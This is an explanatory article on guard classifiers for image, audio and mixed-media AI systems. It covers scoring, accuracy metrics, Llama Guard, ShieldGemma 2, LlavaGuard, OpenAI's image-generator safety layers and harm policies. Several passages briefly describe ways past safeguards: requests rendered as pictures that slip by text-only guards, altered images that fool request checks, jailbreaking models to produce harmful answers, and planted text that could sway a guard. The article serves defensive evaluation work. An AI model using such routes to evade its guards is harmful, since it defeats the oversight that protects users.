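# Guard Classifiers for Image, Audio and Mixed-Media AI Systems

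## What a guard classifier is and how it reaches a verdict

A guard classifier, or guard for short, is a separate model that checks whether the content going into or coming out of an AI system breaks a safety policy. The system it protects, such as an image generator or a chat assistant that accepts photographs, is called the guarded model. The guard outputs a verdict rather than a reply to the user. The verdict is usually a single word, sometimes with a score and the name of the rule that the content breaks. Depending on the verdict, ordinary software then passes the content on, withholds it or sends it to a human reviewer. The first guards for chat assistants read only text. Guards that also take images appeared in 2024, and by 2026 some took video and sound as well.

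The guarded model refuses many harmful requests on its own because its developers train it to. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, classify this training as model-level protection and a guard as system-level protection, and point out that an attacker facing both must get past them at the same time. A guard is also practical for a company that builds on somebody else's model, because the company often cannot retrain the model but can swap the guard, rewrite its policy or change how readily it flags content.

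A guard's block and a model's own refusal look much the same to a user, and published safety figures usually add them together. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted them separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. When a guard blocked a request, it returned a fixed sentence in place of the model's reply, so the researchers could count the guard's blocks by exact match and attribute the remaining refusals to the model. They sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests twice, once as typed text and once as a picture of the same text. One text-only guard blocked all 100 typed requests and another blocked 81, but neither blocked any pictures because the images never reached them. A guard that accepts images blocked 99 of 100 in both forms.

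How much that blindness to images matters depends on the model behind the guard. With a text-only guard in front of one model, 91 of the 100 picture requests ended in a refusal, but all of those refusals came from the model. Counting refusals alone would have hidden the fact that the guard contributed nothing. Pixtral 12B gave harmful answers to 60% of the picture requests with no guard, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that reads images. Judging a guard therefore requires knowing how the guarded model behaves without it.

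### One request, two checks

Suppose a user photographs the bottles under a kitchen sink and asks which to combine to clear a blocked drain. In the first step, prompt classification, the surrounding software sends the photograph and question to the guard before the guarded model receives them. The guard classifies this ordinary household question as "safe", so the request goes on to the guarded model, which writes an answer. In the second step, response classification, the software holds back the answer and sends it to the guard with the photograph and question. The guard should pass an answer that warns against mixing the products. If the answer recommends a mixture that gives off poisonous gas, the guard should return "unsafe", and the user sees a refusal message instead.

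If a check on the input returns "unsafe", the guarded model never runs. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) describes such a check using Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard from Meta. The guard processes the question and the image jointly, and the system refuses the request if the verdict is "unsafe". Each check requires a full pass through the guard before the user sees any of the response.

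Commercial systems use more layers than this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes an image generator with a policy check on the request before it reaches the generator, and a safety model that examines all incoming text and images and then the finished picture. OpenAI tested the system on prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. With the generator called Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, the safety layers blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. For sexual content the figures were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%. The safety layers therefore blocked most of the sexual-content prompts, while over the whole set the generator mostly turned a bad request into an acceptable image. The card gives only a combined figure for the blocking layers, so it doesn't show how much each one adds. The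 test also doesn't measure how often forbidden images appear in ordinary use, because all the prompts were hostile.

### How a vision-language model becomes a classifier

Most image guards begin as a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model converts into lists of numbers. An image encoder produces the equivalent for images. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) outlines the standard method, the vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches that do not overlap, arranges them in a sequence and passes the sequence through a network that relates each patch to the others. In a common design, a further layer then converts the results into lists of numbers of the same length as those for words. The language model can then process image and text tokens together, which is how it connects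 "these bottles" in a question with the bottles in the image. Resolution limits the detail available to the guard. Llama Guard 3 Vision, for example, rescales every image into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels, and it cannot use any detail lost in the rescaling.

An ordinary vision-language model shown the photograph would describe it or chat about it. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, turns the model into a classifier. Each example contains some content, a policy and the correct verdict, and training adjusts the model so that the correct verdict word becomes the most probable next word. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the text model Llama 2 7B produced only malformed output when asked for safety verdicts without fine-tuning, and was therefore given a score of zero. The fine-tuned version gave usable verdicts on the same test. The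 change to the model can be small. NVIDIA made one of its image-and-text guards by training an adapter, a compact set of extra weights, and merging it into Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters.

Older nudity and violence detectors instead output one number for each category, and their developers choose the categories before training. They cannot take the user's question into account, and adding a rule requires new labelled images and retraining. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of video detectors, which mostly recognise particular physical events, such as fights and explosions, and return only a score that a human moderator cannot check.

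Narrow detectors can still outperform broader guards at their own task. In a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, HolmesVAU, a video detector with 2 billion parameters, scored 95.9 out of 100 on a test of violent video, while Llama Guard 4 scored 19.0. Both scores are F1, an accuracy measure explained below. The test did not suit Llama Guard 4, because guards of that type tend to treat video as a set of still images, and HolmesVAU scored only 63.5 on another set of videos. Even so, an operator who needs to detect only one category of content has good reason to include a narrow detector in the trial.

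### Reading a score from "Yes" and "No"

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A guard can use these probabilities directly, without writing out a sentence. ShieldGemma 2 receives an image, the text of one policy and the question of whether the image violates that policy, with an instruction to begin the answer with "Yes" or "No". The software then computes a score from the probabilities of those two words at the start of the answer.

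The plainest way is to take the share that belongs to "Yes". *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a guard from the French company Mistral, does this and flags the content when the share exceeds 0.5. The formula in ShieldGemma 2 adds two settings, a temperature T and a smoothing term α (alpha):

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL stands for log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word. When T is 1, taking the exponential gives back that probability. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3. With α = 0, the score is 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.70. The smoothing term α pulls the score towards one half, so with α = 0.1 it is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67.

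Smoothing pulls the score more strongly toward 0.5 when the model gives little probability to either word. Suppose the model gives 0.07 to "Yes" and 0.03 to "No", with the remaining 0.90 spread over other words. Without smoothing the score is still 0.70, although the model has hardly answered the question. With α = 0.1 it drops to 0.57, which better reflects how little the two words reveal. A temperature above 1 moves scores toward 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it. For the original pair of 0.7 and 0.3, with no smoothing, T = 2 gives 0.60 and T = 0.5 gives 0.84. As long as α is zero, changing the temperature never alters which of two images scores higher, so an operator could get the same decisions by moving the cut-off.

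Each ShieldGemma 2 request covers one policy. Checking an image against separate rules on sexual content, violence and dangerous activities therefore takes three requests, and Google recommends storing and reusing the computation for the part of the input they share. A score of 0.70 describes the model's preference between two words. It does not mean that 70% of images with that score are harmful, which only a comparison with labelled images can establish.

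### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To act on a score, the operator needs a threshold, the score above which an item counts as flagged. The usual accuracy measures all come from counting what happens at a given threshold. Here is an invented test with 1,000 images, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless images | 45 | 855 | 900 |

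Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The guard flagged 135 images, of which 90 were harmful, so its precision is 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.77 in this example; many papers multiply it by 100. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a guard with poor precision has a low F1 even if its recall is perfect.

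If a higher threshold leads the guard to flag 80 of the harmful images and 18 of the harmless ones, recall falls to 80%, the false positive rate falls to 2%, precision rises to 82% and F1 rises to 0.81. The new setting is better by F1, but it lets ten more harmful images through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a missed image is, which F1 does not measure. Precision also depends on the share of images that are harmful. If only 10 of the 1,000 images were harmful, a guard with the original recall and false positive rate would raise 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones.

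ShieldGemma 2's results on violent images show why a single metric is not enough to judge a guard. Violent images made up 32% of the test set, so a guard that flagged every image would have had a recall of 100% and a precision of 32%. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o mini, given the same policy as ShieldGemma 2, had a recall of 100% and a precision of 40.2%, which means it flagged roughly 70% of the harmless images. ShieldGemma 2 had a recall of 90.4% and a precision of 80.3%, which means it flagged about 10% of the harmless images. The comparison somewhat favours Google's model, since Google generated the test images with its own pipeline and applied its own policy to them.

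### From Llama Guard to the guards of 2026

Most of these guards follow the pattern of Llama Guard, a text-only guard that Meta released in December 2023. Developers could then reuse services built for moderating online comments, such as Google's Perspective API. Inan and colleagues objected that those services did not distinguish the user's words from the AI's, applied a fixed policy, gave developers no way to retrain them, and ran on small models.

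Llama Guard receives a prompt in four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the AI, the conversation, and the required output format. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories on a second line. The probability of the first word is the score. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. The request is safe but the reply is unsafe, and the same model can return both verdicts because only the instruction about whom to judge changes.

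Meta's list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm. The company's in-house red team, staff who normally probe models for weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and three-quarters of these went into training. The examples included 3,915 prompts on criminal planning but only 89 on self-harm. For some training examples, the developers deleted all the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply the list it was given instead of a fixed idea of harm.

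Inan and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect guard. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.764, but the test followed Meta's categories. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored slightly lower than OpenAI's service, 0.847 against 0.856, but rose to 0.872 when the researchers added a few examples to its prompt. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with AI systems, Llama Guard had the higher score, but it was only 0.626. A buyer should expect results closer to those from the outside tests than to those from the maker's own test. Inan and colleagues also warned that all the fine-tuning data was in English, and that text planted in a conversation might manipulate the guard's verdict, since the guard is itself a language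 model.

Many more text guards followed. *SingGuard* (2026) singles out WildGuard (2024), which also detects whether the AI refused. The first image guards built on vision-language models, LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision, came out in 2024, followed by ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4 in 2025. Newer designs rely even less on a fixed list of harms. A policy-conditioned guard reads its policy as text at the time of use, so it can follow a changed policy without retraining. Llama Guard could already do this in part. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) announced a policy-conditioned guard with weights that anyone can download. Its operators write each rule as a yes-or-no question. Reasoning guards such as GuardReasoner-VL (2025) write out an argument before the verdict, and SingGuard combines reasoning with changeable policies. GuardReasoner-Omni (February 2026) extends the reasoning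 approach to video and sound. It judges the sound recording itself, so it can pick up a hostile tone that a transcript would lose.

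## Choosing whether to check the image, the request or the answer

An operator can use a guard to check an image alone, a user's request together with its image, the guarded model's text answer, or an image the model generated. This choice determines which harms the guard can catch and how long the user waits.

### What the guard can see at each point

A guard that checks only the image can run as soon as the user uploads it. It can catch what the picture openly shows, such as nudity or a bloody injury, but it has no information about what the user wants to do with the picture. For example, a portrait of a stranger becomes a privacy problem only when the user asks for the stranger's name.

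If the guard also receives the request, it can connect the question to the portrait, but it still has no information about how the guarded model will respond. The model may refuse many harmful requests or answer them harmlessly, and it can answer an innocent question about drain cleaners with a recipe for poisonous gas.

A check on the text answer covers the words the user is about to read. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for Llama Guard 4, tells developers to include the user's request when checking an answer, and to leave out the answer when checking a request. The request provides needed context because an answer such as "mix the two on the left" could refer to paint or to bleach and acid. But the check judges only the answer, so a user can upload a forbidden image without being flagged if the answer is a bland caption.

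Checking a generated picture catches harmful content that the generator added without being asked. A picture can be harmful because of the information it contains, as well as because of nudity or gore. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the company's attempts to make its generator produce infographics that would help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins. A bioweapons expert judged that a limited number were accurate enough to help. OpenAI now applies an image-specific version of its biological-risk policy to everything that enters or leaves the generator.

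Few guards suit all four jobs. Meta states that Llama Guard 4 is not designed to classify images alone and does not support images made by generative AI. An operator can therefore use it to check requests and answers in a chat assistant, but needs another guard for the output of an image generator. ShieldGemma 2 takes an image and a policy but no user request, so it suits image generator output but is less suited to chat requests and answers.

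### What each check costs in delay

A check on an uploaded image can run while the user is still typing, so the user may never notice a delay. A check on the request delays the start of the answer by one pass through the guard. An operator can hide much of that delay by starting the guarded model at the same time as the guard and discarding its output if the guard returns "unsafe", which wastes some computation.

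The delay from checking the answer is harder to hide because chat assistants normally display words as the model produces them. To check a complete answer, the software must hold all of it back until the check is done. If the model takes eight seconds to write the answer, the user waits eight seconds plus the guard's own time before seeing any of it. The operator can instead check the answer in pieces as the model writes it, but then the user may read the first half of a harmful answer before the guard has enough text to flag it.

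Checking the finished picture adds little to the time people already wait for an image generator. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) gives the shortest generation time as about six seconds, at the lowest quality setting. A half-second check would lengthen that wait by about 8%. The bigger drawback is that the operator has already paid to generate every picture the guard blocks.

Delay also depends on how much text the guard generates. Llama Guard's verdict is a word and perhaps a short list of categories. The reasoning guard from Zhu and colleagues generated an average of 280 tokens per verdict in its first version and 177 after further training that rewarded brevity. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, those verdicts take about 2.8 and 1.8 seconds. An operator who runs such a guard on both the request and the answer adds this delay twice.

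### Llama Guard 3 Vision: requests against answers

Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision is now mainly of historical interest, but its developers, Chi and colleagues, tested the same guard on both requests and answers and published both sets of results in November 2024. They built it for conversations in which a user asks about an image, and they advise against using it for images alone or text alone. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 Vision, a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters. Its 13 harm categories come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and include violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and false information about elections.

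People wrote prompts to go with images for the training data, and Meta's own Llama models wrote both harmless and harmful answers. The researchers got the harmful answers by jailbreaking the models, which means using tricks to get past their trained refusals. Either people or the much larger Llama 3.1 405B then labelled the examples. The final data had 22,500 examples for judging requests and 40,034 for judging answers. Each example had only one image, and the guard accepts only one.

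The researchers reused the first Llama Guard's method of deleting categories from the list during training. For each example, they removed a random selection of the categories it did not violate. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model had to use the list it was given rather than memorise which number stood for which harm.

One rule exists only because the guard takes images. If a user uploads a photograph of a real person and asks "Do you know the person in the image?", the guard should classify any answer that tries to name the person as a privacy violation, whether or not the name is right. An image-only check could not enforce this rule because the photograph may be an ordinary portrait. A request check could flag the question, but it would also block conversations in which the model would have declined to name anyone.

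Chi and colleagues tested the guard on Meta's internal test set and gave the same taxonomy to two general-purpose OpenAI models for comparison:

| Model | What it judged | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Requests | 0.623 | 0.052 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4o | Requests | 0.843 | 0.485 | 0.661 |
| GPT-4o mini | Requests | 0.943 | 0.681 | 0.643 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Answers | 0.916 | 0.016 | 0.938 |
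| GPT-4o | Answers | 0.788 | 0.243 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o mini | Answers | 0.820 | 0.313 | 0.641 |

At these rates, Llama Guard 3 Vision would miss 377 of every 1,000 harmful requests but only 84 of every 1,000 harmful answers. It would also flag 52 of every 1,000 harmless requests and 16 of every 1,000 harmless answers. The OpenAI models caught more of the harmful requests but also flagged about half or more of the harmless ones. The scoring partly explains these high rates, because OpenAI's service sometimes refused to classify an item and the researchers counted each refusal as "unsafe".

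Chi and colleagues attribute the gap between requests and answers to ambiguity. In their example, a user asks "how do I buy this" beside a picture of several objects. Suppose the picture shows a kettle and a handgun. Whether the request is harmful depends on which one the user means, and even a more capable guard could not tell. If the guarded model replies with a list of kitchen shops, the ambiguity is gone. The researchers recommend checking the answer in such cases, and using both checks against deliberate attackers, who had more success against the request check when they altered the image.

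The figures for answers are averages over categories with very different scores. F1 was 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons but 0.764 for specialized advice and 0.698 for child exploitation, the lowest of the 13 categories. An operator most concerned about one of the weak categories should not rely on the overall F1 of 0.938.

### What Llama Guard 4 changed

In 2025, Meta replaced Llama Guard 3 Vision and its text-only counterpart with a single guard, Llama Guard 4. Meta's model card, on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, describes how the company made it from Llama 4 Scout. Each of Scout's layers contains one sub-network that processes every token and sixteen others that a router switches between. Meta deleted the sixteen and the router, then fine-tuned the remaining model, which fits on a single graphics processor.

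The new guard accepts several images in one request, and most of its multi-image training examples had two to five. It also adds a fourteenth category, for text only, that covers attempts to abuse tools that run code. About three-quarters of the training data was text without images. The guard handles text in several languages, but Meta optimised it for English and advises developers to use English text when a request includes an image.

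Meta published accuracy figures only for checking answers. For conversations with one image, the guard had a recall of 41%, a false positive rate of 9% and an F1 of 38%. For those with several images, it had a recall of 61%, a false positive rate of 9% and an F1 of 52%. Its recall was 10 points higher than Llama Guard 3 Vision's for one image and 20 points higher for several. The comparison for several images favors the new model, because the old one could take only one image and was given just the last in each conversation.

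These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If recall of 41% is a gain of 10 points, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught about 31% of harmful answers on this test, although Chi and colleagues at the same company had measured 91.6% on the same task. Different averaging may explain some of the gap, since the newer figures give all 13 categories equal weight, so rare, difficult categories count as much as common ones. The test set may also have been harder. An operator needs to test a guard on the product's own traffic before relying on either figure.

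An outside test came closer to the lower figures. Zhu and colleagues measured an average F1 of 38.8 for Llama Guard 4 on requests with images and 42.7 on answers. Their own 7-billion-parameter model, GuardReasoner-Omni, scored 92.4 and 70.6. The request comparison is unfair to Llama Guard 4 because three of the five test sets contained images without text, which Meta says its guard is not designed for. The answer comparison used conversations about images, which is closer to the guard's intended use, but GuardReasoner-Omni had the advantage of training on data from the same collection.

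GuardReasoner-Omni did much better on requests than on answers, while Meta found the reverse for Llama Guard 3 Vision. The request tests for GuardReasoner-Omni consisted largely of pictures that are harmful or harmless in themselves, so they contained few ambiguous requests like "how do I buy this". Meta's finding that answers are easier to judge therefore applies to questions about images, but may not hold for other kinds of request.

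Besides accuracy, the choice can depend on when each check acts. According to Meta's model card, a request check stops harmful content before the guarded model responds, while an answer check gives the model a chance to respond safely to a harmful request. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking requests reduced harmful answers more than checking answers did, but it also increased refusals more. Meta gives no numbers for these results and warns that other operators may see different ones.

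### Checks before and after image generation

OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, arranges its checks much like the later Images 2.5. Classifiers check the request before generation. A second guard, which can reason about both text and images, checks everything the user supplied and then the finished image. Either guard can stop the process.

To measure the layers separately, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, let the generator make them, and checked what each layer would have caught. An AI grader decided which pictures broke the policy by taking the consensus of ten judgments. OpenAI tested the ordinary "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons before it draws. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts more than once to collect enough pictures.

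| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the picture check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the prompt check alone would have let through 156 forbidden pictures, and the picture check alone 87. With both, 27 got through. The two checks made largely separate mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated, about 20 pictures would have got past both in instant mode and 56 in thinking mode, close to the actual 27 and 58. This is a good reason to use two checks, at least where one examines the prompt and the other examines the resulting picture.

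Both checks caught a smaller share of forbidden pictures in thinking mode, but users would have seen a forbidden picture in under 1% of attempts in either mode. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into acceptable pictures, which left far fewer forbidden ones for the guards to catch. The remaining ones probably came from requests whose harm was harder to recognise, which would explain why the prompt check caught fewer than half of them. A guard's recall can therefore fall when the model it guards improves, even though the guard is no worse.

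OpenAI later tested Images 2.0 on a different set of hostile prompts, as a baseline for its successor, and 1.64% of them produced a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. The rate for Images 2.5 with the Sunburst generator was 1.09%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The newer system also analyses an uploaded picture and the editing instruction together. This addresses a risk specific to editing, where an ordinary photograph of a public figure and an ordinary instruction can produce a convincing fake.

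All these tests used only hostile prompts, so a system that refused every request would have scored perfectly. The Images 2.0 card has no figure for over-blocking, the refusal of harmless requests. OpenAI (2025) did publish one for its first GPT-4o image generator, in an addendum to the GPT-4o system card. With only the blocking layers active, the system avoided unsafe results in 95.5% of cases and wrongful refusals in 94.1%. OpenAI then added the refusals of the chat model, which reads the request first and can decline to call the generator. The first figure rose to 97.1%, but the second fell to 85.6%.

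Adding the chat model's refusals reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. These rates come from test sets and do not describe ordinary traffic. Even a much lower rate would produce many wrongful blocks on a large service. OpenAI reports that people make 4 billion images a week with its tools, so one wrongful block for every thousand images made would add up to 4 million a week.

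### A category may cover text but not images

A guard that accepts images does not necessarily apply all its categories to them. OpenAI's free moderation service, which runs a model called omni-moderation, returns scores for 13 categories and subcategories. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), these cover the two media as follows:

| Harm | Text | Images |
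|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes |
| Violence, including graphic violence | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm, including intent and instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Hate, including threats | Yes | No |
| Harassment, including threats | Yes | No |
| Advice on illegal acts, including violent ones | Yes | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | Yes | No |

Suppose a user posts a racist cartoon with no caption. The service can score the cartoon for violence or nudity, but its hate category does not apply to images. A low hate score for the cartoon means only that the service did not check it for hate. The operator could easily misread the score as a clean result, because the same category works on typed insults.

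OpenAI launched the model in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) and said it was working to extend image support to more categories. The June 2026 information sheet for the same version of the model still lists the original six categories and subcategories for images. In November, OpenAI (2026) documented a separate classifier for child sexual abuse images, which covers part of the gap. The June sheet reports accuracy only for text, so operators have to measure the model's accuracy on images themselves.

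### Matching products to checkpoints

The table below applies these findings to common products. The last column is for an operator who can run only one check and whose guard covers the relevant harms in the relevant medium.

| Product | Check before the model runs | Check after the model runs | If only one check is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo hosting, or filtering an image collection, with no AI reply | Each image alone | None | The image |
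| Chat assistant that answers questions about photographs | Request with its image | Complete text answer, with the request as context | The answer |
| Chat assistant that must display words immediately | Request with its image | Answer in pieces as it grows | The request, at the price of more missed harms and more refusals |
| Assistant that often receives photographs of people | Request with its image | Text answer, under a rule against naming people | The answer |
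| Generator that makes pictures from text | Text request | Finished picture | The finished picture |
| Editor that changes uploaded pictures | Uploaded picture together with the instruction | Edited picture | The edited picture |

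## Writing the harm policy the guard applies

The same image can be acceptable on one service and forbidden on another, so a guard needs a policy as well as an image. A policy-conditioned guard takes this policy as text, which the operator has to write. An existing harm taxonomy, which lists and defines the harm categories a guard applies, is a useful starting point.

### What published taxonomies cover

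| Taxonomy | Harm categories | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, in Llama Guard 3 Vision | 13 | Among others: violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, child exploitation, privacy, defamation, specialized advice, elections |
| LlavaGuard | 9 | Hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, disasters or emergencies |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 3 | Sexual content, violence, dangerous activities |
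| SingGuard | 7, with 26 subcategories | Sexual content, crime and public safety, unethical behaviour, cybersecurity, manipulation of AI systems, politics, animal abuse |
| SafeAtlas-VL, a set of training data | 15, with 55 subcategories | A finer division, with three or four subcategories per category on average |

The MLCommons list suits conversations better than images, because it includes defamation and bad professional advice, which seldom appear in a picture without words. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) uses a taxonomy written for images. It separates nudity from sexual content and adds disasters, since a photograph of victims can be exploitative even if nobody in it has committed a crime.

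The number of categories is a poor guide to how much a taxonomy forbids, because one broad rule on dangerous activities can cover more than five narrow ones. Finer categories mainly help after the verdict, for example when an operator sends self-harm images to one team and suspected fraud to another.

Default categories also reflect their makers' views of what is acceptable. The taxonomy in *SingGuard*, from the Chinese company Ant Group, includes malicious caricature of political leaders, which makes it a poor default for a newspaper that prints cartoons. LlavaGuard's default policy forbids the promotion of alcohol, and in one published example the guard flags a picture of a person with a bottle. A wine merchant would have to change that rule before using the guard.

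### One museum rifle, five verdicts

Suppose someone photographs a modern rifle in a museum display case, and another visitor's face is in clear focus beside it. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, wrote policies for many kinds of service, and five of them apply to this photograph as follows:

| Service | Relevant rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| General social network | Allows weapon displays | Allow |
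| Site for schools and children | Blocks real firearms, even in historical images | Block |
| Military history site | Allows museum displays of weapons | Allow |
| Street-level map service | Blocks clearly identifiable faces | Block, because of the visitor |
| Bank's identity check | Blocks everything except identity documents and bank cards | Block |

A guard that has learned only that rifles are dangerous would get the first and third rows wrong, and one that has learned to allow museum photographs would get the second wrong. The bank's rule is the most unusual of the five because it blocks the photograph for something missing from it, and a list of harms would not include such a rule.

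### LlavaGuard's "should not" and "can" lists

LlavaGuard, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, was an early attempt at an image guard whose policy can be changed. For each of nine categories, the policy lists what an image should not contain and what it can. The "should not" list for weapons and substance abuse includes illegal weapons shown with the intent to promote violence, the use of illegal drugs, and the promotion of tobacco, alcohol or cannabis. The "can" list includes factual information about legal drugs, and it also allows weapons in a legal and safe setting with no sign of an intent to harm, so the museum rifle would pass.

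Helff and colleagues explain that without such detail a model might ban all nudity, including medical and educational images. An operator can change the policy by moving an item from one list to the other, or by declaring that a whole category is no longer a violation.

The guard returns three fields: a rating of "Safe" or "Unsafe", a category, and a rationale of a few sentences. It names a category even for a safe image, if one fits. When the researchers ran it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs used to train image classifiers, it put about 36,000 images in the weapons and substances category and rated 11,000 of those unsafe. An operator who later tightened the weapons rule could start by rechecking the other 25,000 instead of the whole collection. The guard writes the rationale after the rating, so the rationale may help a reviewer but cannot have influenced the rating.

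Three colleagues of the researchers each checked 105 of the guard's assessments. They agreed with 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the rationales. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the reviewers saw the guard's answer before they gave their own.

To teach the guard to follow policy changes, the researchers altered training examples much as Llama Guard's developers had, but marked categories as allowed instead of deleting them. In a policy exception, they allowed the category that the image violates and changed the correct rating to "Safe". For example, a picture of someone using illegal drugs becomes safe under a policy that permits everything in the weapons and substances category. In other examples, they allowed up to three unrelated categories and left the rating unchanged. The drug picture is still unsafe if the policy permits only nudity and animal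 cruelty. Without these examples, the model could have learned that any exception in the policy means "safe".

Helff and colleagues measured the result with two metrics. The Policy Exception Rate (PER) is the share of policy exceptions that the guard classifies correctly. The Policy Exception Score (PES) is the harmonic mean of that rate and balanced accuracy:

PES = 2 × PER × balanced accuracy / (PER + balanced accuracy)

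Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the harmful images that the guard flags and the harmless images that it passes.

### Why a guard that always answers "safe" scores 67

The correct answer to every policy exception is "safe", so a guard that labels everything safe has an exception rate of 100%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, because it passes all the harmless images and flags none of the harmful ones. It still gets a PES of 2 × 100 × 50 / 150, or 66.7.

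Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 66.9 in almost exactly this way. It flagged 0.56% of the unsafe images in LlavaGuard's test. Its developers advise against using it on images alone, which makes this result less surprising. The table gives Helff and colleagues' results as percentages. The exception rates in the last column are calculated from the other published figures.

| Guard | Recall | Balanced accuracy | PES | Exception rate |
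|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.6 | 50.3 | 66.9 | 100 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 45.2 | 66.9 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| ImageGuard | 83.3 | 71.0 | 27.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | 72.9 | 77.3 | 82.2 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 91.4 | 90.8 | 89.9 | 88.9 |

ImageGuard, another image guard built on a vision-language model, caught 83% of the unsafe images but got the lowest score in the table. Its exception rate of 16.7% equals the share of unsafe images it missed. For OpenAI's service, both figures are 54.8%. This match would be expected from a guard that ignores the policy. Such a guard returns the same verdict with and without the exception, so every harmful image it misses under the ordinary policy counts as a correctly handled exception. OpenAI's service got a better PES than ImageGuard because it missed more unsafe images.

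Comparing the exception rate with the share of missed images is more informative. GPT-4o missed 44% of the unsafe images under the ordinary policy but rated 82% of the exceptions safe, so the policy text must have changed some of its ratings. LlavaGuard missed 9% and rated 89% of the exceptions safe, which is strong evidence that it can apply an exception, at least on its makers' own images and in the wording it was trained on. These numbers don't show whether a guard would start blocking something after an operator adds a prohibition.

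### SingGuard and Shieldstral: the policy as an input

*SingGuard* expresses policy conditioning as a mapping:

f(x, P) → (y, z, c)

Here x is the content, which can include a user's request, images and the guarded model's answer. P is the list of active rules. The output has a verdict y, optional written reasoning z, and c, the title of the rule the content breaks, or "Safe". For the museum rifle, the guard should output "unsafe" and the title of the firearms rule under the school rules, and "safe" under the military history rules.

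The guard applies only the rules in P. On the model's download page, inclusionAI, the name under which Ant Group releases the model, warns that a custom policy replaces the default categories. The page's example policy has two rules, one on sexual content and one on real-world crimes. When a user asks where to buy a gun, the guard returns "unsafe" under the crime rule because that rule mentions weapons. An operator may not want this verdict in places where buying a gun is legal. A hateful cartoon should pass under the same policy because neither rule covers hate. On the same page, inclusionAI also advises operators to handle malformed outputs and category names that are not in the active policy. Sending such cases to a human reviewer is safer than treating them as "safe".

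SingGuard's developers trained it on rules they had edited by widening them, narrowing them, adding an exemption or changing the evidence required. After each edit, they worked out the correct verdict again. These edits can make a safe item unsafe or an unsafe item safe, whereas LlavaGuard's exceptions can only make unsafe items safe. The 2,000 test examples are split equally among verdicts that change from safe to unsafe, change from unsafe to safe, stay safe and stay unsafe, so a guard that always answered "safe" would get 50% right.

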